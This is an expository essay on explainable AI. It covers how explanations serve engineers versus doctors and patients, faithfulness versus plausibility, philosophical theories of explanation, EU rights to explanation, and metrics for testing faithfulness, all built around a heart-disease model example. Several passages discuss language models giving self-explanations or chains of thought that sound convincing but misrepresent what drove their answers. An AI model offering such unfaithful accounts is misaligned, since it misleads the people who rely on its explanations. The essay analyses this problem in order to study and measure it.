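# AI explanations as tools for understanding models and as communication with people

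## Model explanations and their two uses

An explanation of an AI model describes why the model gave a particular output or how the model works. It may be a few highlighted words, a rule, a circuit diagram or a paragraph of text. Explanations have two uses. Engineers and researchers study them to find out what a model is doing, while doctors, bank staff, patients and loan applicants use them to understand a decision and act on it. An explanation can serve one use well and the other badly, since an accurate explanation may be useless to its reader and a clear, convincing one may be false.

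### Models, inputs, outputs and internals

A model here is a computer program that turns an input into an output by following patterns it learned from examples. It might take a patient record and output "heart disease" or "no heart disease". Many current models are neural networks, which *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) describes as systems that learn a task directly from raw data, without anyone writing knowledge of the task into them. A network passes its input through many layers of mathematical functions. Training sets the numbers in those functions, called weights. For each new input, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, and then an output. The weights, the activations and the computations that connect them are the model's internals.

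A developer can print every one of these numbers and still not know why the model gave its answer, because such a long chain of functions has no obvious meaning to a person. Short decision trees and simple regression formulas do not have this problem. Camburu notes that some people may still prefer them for that reason in health, credit and criminal justice, even where they are less accurate.

Everything that follows uses one example. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave language models (neural networks that take in and produce text) short patient descriptions and asked whether each patient had heart disease. One description is of a man between 40 and 50 with non-anginal chest pain, meaning pain unlike that caused by a heart short of blood. His blood pressure, cholesterol, blood sugar and resting heart trace are normal. In the paper's opening illustration,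 two patients differ only in age, and the model gives a different answer for each.

Suppose, then, that the model answers "no heart disease" for the man in his forties and "heart disease" once somebody changes his age to 65 and nothing else. Suppose also that it accounts for the first answer like this: the chest pain is not of the kind that points to the heart, so heart disease is unlikely. Age does not come up. The wording is invented, though not far-fetched. In a real explanation that Mayne and colleagues reprint, the model remarks in passing that an age of 40 to 50 raises the baseline risk, and then lists five most important factors without age among them. (Whether a change of age would have flipped that particular answer is another matter.)

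### The forms an explanation takes

| Form | What it is | An example on the patient record |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Scores or highlights on the parts of an input, according to their influence on the output | "Non-anginal chest pain" in dark yellow, "normal cholesterol" in pale yellow |
| Simplified stand-in model | A small, readable model that imitates the large one | "If the pain is non-anginal and the patient is under 55, answer no" |
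| Description of an internal mechanism | An account of what particular parts of the network compute and how they lead to the output | A group of activations that rises with age and pushes the output towards "heart disease" |
| Chain of thought | The reasoning text a language model writes before its answer | "The heart trace is normal. The pain is not anginal. So probably no." |
| Self-explanation | A model's own account, in words, of why it gave an output | "I answered no because the chest pain is non-anginal." |

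Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists the main procedures for computing feature attributions. The most direct deletes or masks one word at a time and measures how much the output changes. Others calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent each word, or how much a word contributes when added to different combinations of the other words. All of them can give each word its own score, but separate scores cannot show that a match between two words mattered. In Sun's example, a fact-checking model has to match the name "Rodney" in a claim with the same name in the evidence.

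A stand-in model may imitate the large model everywhere or only near one input. The best-known local method, LIME, fits a simple model to the large model's behaviour on inputs close to the one being explained, so its result holds for patients much like this one but perhaps not for others. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) points out that somebody has to check the stand-in against the original, check it again whenever either changes, and guard against readers mistaking the simple account for the actual causal mechanism.

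Descriptions of a model's internal mechanisms are meant to capture directly what causes its behavior, and they must meet a strict standard. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, which requires such a description to concern the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a continuous chain of causes, and yield predictions that could turn out wrong.

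Chains of thought and self-explanations need no special tools because the model writes them. Sun recounts that researchers first asked models for chains of thought to get better answers, and only later began to read them as explanations. How easy these explanations are to read is a poor guide to their accuracy. Camburu points out that an argument that looks correct can reassure users even when it does not reflect how the model reached its decision.

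### Measuring a model and telling somebody something

An investigator treats an explanation as a measurement of the model and wants to know whether it is correct and whether a colleague would get the same result, even if it is long, ugly and unintelligible to outsiders. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) extend this use. They argue that explanations could join benchmark scores as a way of evaluating models, provided the claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. For instance, researchers could find a faulty mechanism behind an output that looks fine.

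Explanations can also be used to communicate with people, and their success then depends on what the recipient comes to understand. *See What I Mean?* (2025) distinguishes understandability, a property of the explanation, from understanding, which takes place in the user. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, describes the whole process with two terms from knowledge management research. In "sense-reading", an analyst interprets evidence from the data, the model and its output. In "sense-giving", the analyst passes on a selected account, which the recipient interprets through their own mental model, perhaps taking from it something the analyst never meant. Zhong insists that the recipient's understanding is an empirical question, which displaying information about the model does not settle.

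The same explanation can serve either use. In the patient record with "non-anginal chest pain" highlighted, an engineer can read the highlight as a claim that these words affected the model's output, and test it by deleting them, running the model again and checking whether its confidence drops. A doctor can use the same highlight to decide which part of the record to reread. The engineer's test doesn't show whether the doctor looked in the right place, and the doctor could find the highlight helpful even if the words had no effect on the output.

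The two uses can call for different explanations, as a study by Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, suggests. They interviewed ten people about how they judge whether a product review is genuine, then had language models use those terms to explain the output of software that detects fake reviews. In a study with 166 participants, these written explanations had advantages over word highlights in understandability, satisfaction, perceived trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions. Naveed and colleagues think the highlights did worse because genuine and fake reviews share much of their vocabulary, so the highlighted words tend to reflect statistical correlations that the software learned, and people do not judge reviews by such correlations. That is a defect for a shopper, but it may be the most valuable information on the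 screen for an engineer, because it reveals that the software works from cues no person would use. The participants' ratings show only how well the explanations serve shoppers, not whether the written explanations were true of the software.

### What the engineer, the doctor and the patient need

The engineer wants to know what the model will do on new records and whether it has learned something it should not have. Camburu retells a well-known warning about neural networks that outperformed traditional methods at predicting which pneumonia patients were in danger. In the training data, patients with asthma died less often because hospitals, knowing their risk was higher, treated them sooner and more attentively. A model that relied on this pattern would mark high-risk patients as safe. An engineer looking for this kind of fault needs to see every factor that changes the answer, including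 those that sound absurd. The chest pain explanation doesn't help this engineer because it omits the factor that flipped the model's answer.

The doctor has to decide how far to trust the verdict on her patient. She needs to know when a small change in the patient's details would change the verdict, but she does not need to see the model's weights or activations. If age alone can turn a "no" into a "yes", she may want to look harder at a patient a few years older, or ask whether the model relies on age more than the evidence warrants. But the explanation would lead her to conclude that the type of pain decided the verdict, and because that agrees with her training, she has little reason to check.

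The patient is owed a justification, which Camburu treats as an ethical matter and, in some countries, a legal one. It needs to address his own case in words he knows, and it should probably be short. "Your pain isn't the type we worry about" meets these requirements, but it may also leave him believing that he has nothing to think about until the pain changes. With this model, getting a year older could be enough to change the prediction, even if his pain stays the same.

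### Four words for judging an explanation

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation represents what produced the model's output. The chest pain explanation falls short because it omits age. Provided that the model answers consistently when asked the same question again, the altered record shows that age made the difference between the two answers. The explanation may still be right about the type of pain, which may well have pushed the model towards "no".

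*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation seems to people, whether or not it is faithful. The chest pain explanation is very plausible. Doctors do reason from the type of pain, so it sounds like something a competent colleague would say.

*Legibility* is how easily a reader can follow a text, whether or not the text is faithful or well reasoned. A short sentence about chest pain is legible to nearly anyone. A longer version that mentions a flat ST segment (a feature of the heart trace) would be less legible to the patient but might be more faithful.

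*Simulatability* is how well a recipient can predict the model's outputs with the help of an explanation. For example, a colleague sees the first record, the answer "no" and the explanation, and is asked what the model will answer for the same man at 65. The colleague reasons that the pain is the same and predicts "no" again, but the model answers "yes". The altered record is a counterfactual, a changed version of the input used to test what the explanation implies. Mayne and colleagues base their test of faithfulness on predictions like the colleague's. In an older sense, a model is simulatable if it is simple enough for a person to hold in mind all at once.

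### How the distinction entered AI research

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguished descriptive explanations from persuasive ones. A descriptive explanation matches the underlying model as closely as its format allows. A persuasive one matches it less closely in order to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or patience. In Herman's example, a researcher prunes a decision tree from 40 levels to 10 so that people can read it. This makes the explanation persuasive rather than descriptive, even though nobody intended to deceive. Herman worried, partly on ethical grounds, that researchers who score explanations by asking people will drift towards explanations that fit what people already believe.

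Herman saw a danger in tailoring explanations to people, but Miller (2018) argued in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that AI researchers were neglecting existing research on how people explain things. The survey, first posted in 2017, drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. It found that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, expect one or two selected causes rather than the complete set, and find causes more satisfying than statistics. It also found that explaining is a social act, which depends on what the explainer thinks the listener already believes. Borrowing the phrase "the inmates running the asylum", Miller warned that AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about good explanations.

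Hase and Shen, summarising Miller in a review of 70 papers, give the example of the space shuttle Challenger. People explain its explosion by citing the faulty seals and not the oxygen in the air, though the oxygen was also necessary. People normally leave causes out when they communicate, so an explanation is not bad merely because it is incomplete. In the heart disease example, the chest pain explanation is bad because it leaves out age, which is the only possible answer if the patient asks why he got a "no" when an older man with the same record got a "yes".

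Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) settled the vocabulary in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They complained that researchers were mixing up readability, plausibility and faithfulness, and asked them to define and test faithfulness separately. To illustrate the harm, they described a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. They also argued that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one.

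A thought experiment in the same paper shows that an explanation can help people without being faithful to the model. A system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight misrepresented how the model worked. Because explanations simplify and so always lose something, Jacovi and Goldberg called for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no.

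*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) suggests that when a robot's behaviour puzzles its user, an explanation the user is likely to understand or accept may be better than a true one, as long as it plausibly accounts for what the user will see. That is defensible for a robot's route around a building, but much harder to defend for the judge or the doctor.

Researchers still confuse plausibility with faithfulness when they test explanations. Hase and Shen found many papers that score a model's explanations by how closely they resemble explanations people wrote, which measures plausibility and can reward a method for being deceptive. Sun later compared several kinds of highlights on both plausibility and faithfulness. Highlights that pair whole phrases did best on most measures, but among these Sun found a trade-off between matching the words human annotators had marked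 and scoring well on one standard measure of faithfulness.

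## Deciding what an explanation has to achieve

Judging an explanation requires knowing what it is meant to do. Philosophers disagreed about this long before neural networks existed. Some judged an explanation only by its relation to the thing it explains, which is roughly the standard engineers use. Others held that an explanation always answers somebody's question, so whether it is good depends partly on who is asking. Much of this disagreement is only apparent, but part of it has returned in arguments about AI.

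### Accounts that look to the thing explained

In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that a scientific explanation is an argument. Its premises are at least one general law and some particular facts, and its conclusion is the event to be explained. For example, metal expands when it gets hot, this rail is metal, and the sun heated it, so it expanded. If the premises are true and the conclusion follows from them, the explanation is correct, whoever reads it. Hempel knew that people also talk of explaining something *to* somebody, but he left this out of his definition because he considered it a separate, practical matter.

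A well-known counterexample, due to the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, concerns a flagpole. Given the pole's height, the sun's position and the laws of optics, you can deduce the length of the shadow. You can also use the same laws to deduce the pole's height from its shadow. Both arguments have the form that Hempel required, yet the shadow does not explain why the pole is so tall. In *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World* (1984), Wesley Salmon concluded that explaining an event means showing how it fits into the causal processes that produced it. He called this the ontic conception of explanation, because it concerns what exists rather than what anyone knows or expects.

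The flagpole problem also arises in AI. Suppose a model outputs "heart disease" for nearly all the records from a hospital's geriatric ward, although it is never given the ward. Somebody who knows which ward a record came from can predict the answer very well, but the model did not use the ward to produce it.

### Accounts that start from a question

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen treated an explanation as an answer to a why-question and pointed out that the same words can express several such questions. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may mean why Adam ate it and not Eve, why he ate an apple and not a pear, or why he ate it instead of giving it back. Van Fraassen called the alternatives the asker has in mind the contrast class. He added that each question also has a standard of relevance, an idea of what sort of thing would count as a reason.

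Miller calls the alternative a foil and illustrates it with an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods. In Miller's simple table of features, a fly has six legs, no sting, five eyes and two wings. If a user asks why the program labelled a picture "fly" instead of "spider", it can answer that the animal has six legs, not eight. If the foil is "beetle", the program has to cite the five eyes instead, because beetles also have six legs but only two eyes. If the foil is "bee", it can cite the missing sting or the number of wings. All these answers are true of the same output, but the wrong one doesn't answer the user's question. Miller's imaginary user also asks why the program did not answer "octopus", and learns that it can only name arthropods. A question with an impossible foil can reveal that the user has misunderstood what the program is for.

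People often don't state the foil when they ask for an explanation. Miller suggests that the explainer can then use the normal case as the foil. For example, a patient who asks about a glaucoma diagnosis would be told how his eyes differ from those of a typical person without the disease.

Peter Achinstein, in *The Nature of Explanation* (1983), shifted the emphasis from the answer to the person giving it. On his account, people explain something by uttering words that they intend to make it understandable, and they must believe that the words give a correct answer. As Miller recounts, the psychologist Denis Hilton added the listener, observing that someone always explains something to someone. Hilton divided explaining into two stages. The explainer first diagnoses why the event happened, then presents the result, trying to close a particular gap in the listener's knowledge. Hilton argued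 that the second stage is a conversation and follows the rules of conversation.

He took those rules from the philosopher Paul Grice, who described four groups of maxims that people follow when they talk cooperatively:

- **Quality:** do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack evidence for.
- **Quantity:** give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
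- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

Listeners rely on these maxims to work out things the speaker has not said. In Miller's example, someone asked about the food at an event replies that it was certainly healthy, and the listener gathers that it was not very nice. For the same reason, a partial explanation can mislead without containing a false statement. "I answered no because the chest pain is non-anginal" may be true, but a listener who expects as much information as the exchange needs will conclude that nothing else in the record would have changed the answer.

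Grice was describing speakers who have beliefs and want to cooperate. A program that highlights words has no beliefs or desire to cooperate, and it is not obvious that a language model has them. The maxims still matter because people expect explanations to follow them, even when the explanations come from a machine. Miller cites de Graaf and Malle's argument that people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents and so expect the kind of explanation from them that people give.

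### How far the accounts conflict

Miller distinguishes the mental work of finding causes, the explanation that results, and the social process of communicating it. Hempel and Salmon set conditions for the explanation itself, while Hilton and Achinstein were mostly concerned with communicating it. One explanation can meet all of these conditions, but it can also meet only some. A doctor who tells a patient the correct cause of his pain in Latin he doesn't understand has the right content but has failed to explain it to him. The answer is still a matter of fact when the question includes a foil, the case used for contrast. If the patient asks why a model gave him a "no" and an older man with the same record a "yes", he has chosen the comparison, but whether age made the difference is a fact about the model.

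Angela Potochnik objected to treating communication as a separate, later stage. In *Scientific Explanation: Putting Communication First* (2016), she argued that an explanation must both depict what is responsible for the event and be able to create understanding in its audience, and that philosophers had mostly neglected the second requirement. Nobody can pass on the entire causal history of an event, so the explainer has to select from it, and a sensible selection depends on who is asking and why. The audience therefore affects the content as well as the wording. This seems right, though the audience can affect only which truths are included.

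Van Fraassen's standard of relevance is more troublesome. Philip Kitcher and Salmon objected in 1987 that he had put no limits on it, so someone who believes in astrology could get a perfectly good explanation of a death from the position of the planets. A clinician who counts only medical facts as relevant could make a similar mistake with a model that uses a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, because she would get an explanation about the lungs that left out the label. The person asking may choose the foil, but the model determines what affects its output, even when the cause is odd.

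One disagreement remains even after content and act have been separated, namely whether an account that is false can explain anything at all.

### The same dispute about neural networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) side with Salmon in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the mechanisms inside neural networks. They argue that a network that handles new inputs well must have learned some structure from its training data, and that this structure already contains the reason for each output. They call an ideal account of this structure the "ur-explanation", and hold that it exists whether or not anyone looks for it. An investigator's explanation can therefore be right or wrong about the network, not just consistent with its behavior.

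They therefore divide faithfulness into two kinds. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that it also gets the steps in between right. This requires the explanation to imply intermediate values **s**ᵢ at each layer *i* that closely match the activations **x**ᵢ the network computes on the inputs in question. If the rule "if the pain is non-anginal and the patient is under 55, answer no" gives the model's answer on every record it covers, it is behaviourally faithful for those records. But if the network adds up a risk score in which age and type of pain are two of many terms, the rule misdescribes the steps. The doctor could still use the rule safely, but an engineer who wanted to change the number 55 would not find it inside the network.

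Andrés Páez argued for nearly the opposite in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He held that researchers should aim at understanding and relax the demand that explanations be true, because that demand can't be met for many machine-learning models. On his view, simplified stand-in models are the best way to understand a complicated model, even though they misdescribe it.

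Páez disagrees with Ayonrinde and Jaburi about the role of truth, and they cannot both be right, but the disagreement matters less in practice if the explainer states the claim carefully. It is usually better to make a smaller claim that is true than to excuse a larger one that is false. The network just described does not check whether the patient is under 55, but the explainer can truthfully say that, for patients with this kind of pain, it answers as if it did. This claim gives the doctor everything she could have used in the false one, and people can test it by running the model.

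Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's existing concepts and goals. Someone who must guarantee the behaviour of a safety-critical system needs more precision than someone who only wants to monitor or steer it. They also point out that an explanation must be more than accurate and compact, since a zip file compresses data very well without helping anyone understand it. They admit that networks may use "alien concepts", which affect the output but which no human could grasp, so some true explanations may be beyond human understanding. They conjecture that few important concepts are of this kind, but they offer no argument and leave the claim for others to prove or refute.

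Miller's claim that explanation is social conflicts only partly with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view. Miller writes about everyday explanations of single events, given to people, and still requires them to cite causes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write about networks as objects of science, and say explicitly that how anyone uses the output is secondary. They disagree with Miller about what to do when people prefer an explanation that is less likely to be true, which is a question about simplification.

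### Four things to settle first

Before testing an explanation, evaluators should write down who will receive it, what question it answers, what decision depends on the answer, and what consequences a mistake would have.

*The recipient* determines how much an explanation needs to say. One that mentions non-anginal pain has to define the term for the patient but not for the doctor. The recipient's purpose matters as much as their knowledge. In an experiment by Vasilyeva and colleagues that Miller reports, participants had to find out what caused certain traits in organisms, sort the organisms into groups, or say what the traits were for. They preferred explanations of the type that fitted their task. A high rating is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the raters were trying to do.

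*The question* should include its "rather than" alternative and make clear which kind of "why" is meant. In an example Miller borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, people can ask why planets are round and why ball bearings are round, but only ball bearings are round for a purpose. Similarly, someone who asks why the model answered "no" may want to know the process that led to the answer, or the grounds that would justify it. Those grounds can come from a cardiology textbook without anyone having examined the model.

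*The decision* is whatever the recipient might do differently after hearing the explanation. *The consequences of error* determine which mistakes the explanation most needs to prevent. For the doctor, an unnecessary test is a nuisance, while false reassurance could lead to a patient's death.

| Purpose | Recipient | Question | Decision | Costliest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Engineer | Why "no" for this man rather than "yes", as for the same man at 65? | What to change in the data or the training | Repairing something that did not cause the fault |
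| Auditing | Inspector | Why does the model miss more cases in women than in men, rather than equally many? | Whether to allow the model's use | Approving a model with a hidden fault |
| Contesting a decision | Refused applicant | Why did I get a refusal rather than an acceptance? | Whether to correct the data, appeal or give up | Appealing against a reason that played no part |
| Taking advice | Doctor | Why "no" rather than "yes" for my patient? | Whether to follow the model or order more tests | Trusting a wrong "no" |
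| Learning | Student | Why does this heart trace suggest disease rather than a harmless variation? | What to believe about hearts | Taking a quirk of the model for a medical fact |

An inspector needs the same accuracy as an engineer, but the company that supplies the explanation may want the model to pass. She should therefore prefer claims she can check herself on many records to a few hand-picked cases. Miller warns that explaining every decision may become a distraction as users get to know a system, so the doctor may be better off seeing explanations only when an answer is surprising or when a small change in the record would reverse it.

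An explanation used for teaching has to be true of the model, and, unlike with the other purposes, the model also has to be right about the world. The pneumonia model in Camburu's account had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. A medical student who fully understood a faithful explanation of that model would learn something false and dangerous if she took it as a lesson about asthma.

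### True or false, understood or misunderstood

An explanation may or may not be true of the model, and its recipient may or may not understand it, so there are four possible outcomes. The table describes each one for the heart disease model.

| | The recipient understands it | The recipient misunderstands it |
|---|---|---|
| **True of the model** | "For this record the model answers no. With the age changed to 65, it answers yes." The doctor concludes that age alone can change the answer, and looks harder at older patients. | The patient reads the same two sentences and concludes that his heart is safe until he turns 65. |
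| **False of the model** | "Only the type of pain mattered. Age makes no difference." The doctor believes it, expects a "no" for the same man at 65, and is wrong. | The doctor skims the same two sentences, assumes that any heart model takes age into account, and looks harder at older patients anyway. |

The patient's mistake is understandable. The explanation covers only two ages, and it describes a model's output, not his arteries. Better wording could prevent this mistake, for instance by adding that the answer may change well before 65 and that the model can be wrong.

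The doctor who understood the false explanation came to the wrong conclusion about older patients, while the doctor who skimmed it took a sensible precaution by luck. A clearer version would have led the second doctor to the same wrong conclusion. Making an explanation easier to understand can therefore do harm if nobody has checked that it is true. A study that counted only good decisions would have recorded the false explanation as a success for the doctor who skimmed it.

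The original chest pain explanation's place in the table depends on which question it is meant to answer. It may be true as a claim that the type of pain counted towards the "no", but it is false as an answer to why the older man got a "yes". Anyone testing the explanation therefore has to decide first which question it should answer.

### How much an explanation may leave out

Scientists often use simplifications they know to be untrue, and whether one is acceptable depends on what it is for. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. Physicists accept this at ordinary pressures, where the molecules' size and attraction barely affect the quantities being calculated, but it gives wrong answers at very high pressures.

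Brent Mittelstadt, Chris Russell and Sandra Wachter applied this to AI in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2019). They argued that the simplified stand-ins researchers offer as explanations are closer to scientific models than to everyday explanations. A trained professional can use them to predict what the complex system will do and where it might fail. They compared such a stand-in to a do-it-yourself kit, from which a practitioner can build answers to "what if" questions. A loan applicant given the kit would have to work out those answers herself, and she may not know when it stops working. Mittelstadt and his colleagues suggested that a contrastive answer would often be easier for such people to use.

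In an experiment Miller describes, Kulesza and colleagues compared two ways of simplifying explanations of song recommendations. They varied the explanations' soundness (whether what they stated was correct) and completeness (whether they covered all the underlying causes). Explanations that were both sound and complete gave people the best grasp of how the recommender worked, but took more effort than people thought worthwhile. Complete but partly incorrect explanations helped people more than correct but incomplete ones, although they reduced trust. The correct but incomplete ones were the least popular and led to more requests for clarification. Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness. That is a useful warning about omissions, but little is at stake in a song recommendation, so the result doesn't justify putting incorrect statements in a medical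 explanation.

Herman's ethical objection to these compromises is that readers don't know what was left out of an explanation simplified to suit them, while the person who simplified it does. The readers asked for transparency but got an explanation adjusted to their tastes, possibly including their prejudices. Herman proposed that researchers keep control of the tradeoff between accuracy and readability so that it does not happen unnoticed, but did not demand that every explanation be complete.

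Miller's advice for designers seems to invite this problem. For explanations meant to generate trust, Miller suggests that simplicity, generality and coherence should count alongside, or even above, how likely the explanation is to be true. Miller also describes research by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in which participants had to explain a patient's symptoms by one disease or by several. They tended to choose the single disease even when she gave them figures that made the combination more likely, although the figures weakened this tendency. A company that adjusted its explanations until customers accepted them would therefore probably end up giving a single, simple cause for everything it explained. People relying on the model would then trust it more than they should.

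An explanation can reasonably leave something out if the recipient would make the same decision after seeing it. It can leave out the patient's normal cholesterol if no plausible change in it would alter the model's answer, but it has to include his age. When the explainer isn't sure what can be left out, it is safer to say that the explanation is simplified and which cases it holds for.

### The right to an explanation in European law

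European law has had to apply both standards at once. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22).

A mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also showed her a score that suggested very good credit, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal. The explanation was easy to read, but the Vienna court dealing with the dispute saw clear signs that the information in it was false.

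The Vienna court's expert thought that the agency should give her the personal data it used, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which different data would earn the same value. The expert also thought it should give her a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check this information. The Court of Justice of the European Union instead held that she has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The company must explain the process even if it is complex.

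The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful, and the rest of the sentence concerns what the recipient can understand. The court derived both requirements from the purpose of the right, which is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it. It also compared translations of "meaningful". The Dutch word means useful and the Romanian word means relevant, while the English and German words can mean intelligible as well as valuable. The court treated these meanings as complementary.

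The judges suggested that, for a credit profile, the national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This fits van Fraassen and Miller fairly well, because it answers the question "why a refusal rather than an acceptance?" She must also be able to understand which of her personal data the process used. Otherwise she might learn that a higher income would have helped, but not that her address had counted against her.

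It is less clear how anyone can check that a company's explanation is accurate. The Vienna court had worried that the right would be worthless if companies could give incorrect information. The Court of Justice required Dun & Bradstreet to explain how the actual result came about, including why it differed from the one CK had seen, but did not order the comparison list that the expert wanted. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This arrangement could also let someone with more expertise compare the short explanation with the real process, although the judges designed it to weigh secrecy against access rather than to test accuracy.

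Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a second right. When an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision about someone, that person can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also be listed in Annex III of the Act, and one category on that list is exempt. The GDPR provision covers decisions made solely by automated means, while Article 86 also covers decisions a person makes based on the system's output.

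Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus. The amended Article 113 postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date on which the Act became generally applicable. On the wording, then, the right already applies. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a company could argue that no system counts as high-risk for the purposes of Article 86 until December 2027. Older systems may stay outside the Act for longer because, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), high-risk systems already on the market before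 the relevant date come under it only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

The GDPR may change too. In August, Kowalski (2026) reported in *AI Act* that a second proposal, which would amend the GDPR, was still before the European Parliament.

The man with chest pain may not be covered by either right. If his doctor reads the model's answer and then decides for herself, the decision is probably not solely automated, so the GDPR right would not apply. Article 86 of the AI Act covers only systems under Annex III, and diagnostic software that is high-risk because it is a medical device comes under Annex I. His claim to an explanation would then rest on what his doctor owes him under medical ethics and national law.

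## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

To test whether an explanation is faithful, an evaluator has to change the input or the model and observe how the model responds. Asking people whether the explanation looks right is not enough. The evaluator can delete the words the explanation cites, scramble the model's weights, or overwrite some of its activations.

### Why human-written explanations are the wrong yardstick

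Jacovi and Goldberg advised researchers not to test faithfulness against "gold" explanations, which people write or mark in advance as correct. They reasoned that an explanation also has to account for the model's mistakes. Suppose the heart disease model answers "no" because of a hospital code at the top of the record. The faithful explanation names the code, but no cardiologist would have marked it. The true explanation would therefore score worse against the cardiologist's marks than a false one about chest pain.

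Explanations that agree better with people's judgments are sometimes less faithful to the model. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) gathered seven text datasets in which people had marked the evidence for the right answer, and scored several highlighting methods on faithfulness and on agreement with those marks. On film reviews, highlights based on attention weights (numbers inside the network that set how strongly it draws on each word) matched the human marks better than LIME's did, scoring 0.417 to LIME's 0.280 on a scale that ends at 1. Random highlights scored 0.259. But LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness described below, by 0.187 to 0.129. On two of the other datasets, LIME beat attention on both agreement and faithfulness.

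In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested three language models on about 400 examples each. Across individual explanations, they found almost no correlation between overlap with human marks and the paper's faithfulness score. Samples of that size could have missed a weak correlation but probably not a strong one.

Hase and Shen see one good use for human explanations, which is to help show whether a model reasons as people do. This works only if someone has already established that the model's own explanations are faithful.

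### Deleting and isolating the highlighted words

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures that researchers still use widely. Write *m*(*x*)ⱼ for the probability that the model *m* gives to its original answer *j* when it receives the input *x*, and *r* for the highlighted words. Then:

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*)ⱼ − *m*(*x* without *r*)ⱼ

sufficiency = *m*(*x*)ⱼ − *m*(*r* alone)ⱼ

The evaluator runs the model three times. Suppose it gives "no heart disease" a probability of 0.90 on the full record, 0.35 after she deletes the highlighted words "non-anginal chest pain", and 0.85 when she gives it only those words. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Both results favour the explanation. The sufficiency score is easy to misread because a *low* score means that the highlighted words are nearly sufficient.

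Deleting the highlighted words from this record greatly reduced the model's confidence, and the model was nearly as confident with those words alone as with the whole record. Some of the highlighted words may still not have mattered. Highlighting the whole record would give a perfect sufficiency score of 0, so a comparison between methods is fair only if they highlight equal amounts. DeYoung and colleagues kept the amounts equal by deleting the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words in turn and averaging the results.

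The numbers also don't show that the rest of the record is unimportant. The model gave 0.85 when the patient's age was missing, but we can't infer from this how it answers when the age is 65. The older man's record contains the same highlighted words, and he gets a "yes". An explanation can do well on both measures and still mislead the doctor about age.

A low comprehensiveness score can be misleading too. If the record mentions the type of pain twice, in different words, deleting one mention may change nothing because the model can use the other.

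Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, give "sufficiency" a different meaning, which does take the older man into account. Their measure is the probability that another input gets the same answer, given that the explanation also holds for it:

sufficiency at *x* = Pr( *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) ), with *x*′ drawn from the inputs that share the stated property

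To test "the pain is non-anginal" as an explanation for a model's "no", an evaluator would collect other patients with non-anginal pain and count how many also get a "no". She might find 90 out of 100 at a student clinic and 40 out of 100 on a geriatric ward, so the same explanation of the same model would score 0.90 at the clinic and 0.40 on the ward. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on the population, and that evaluators may have to measure it again wherever a hospital or company starts using the system.

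### When the test damages the input

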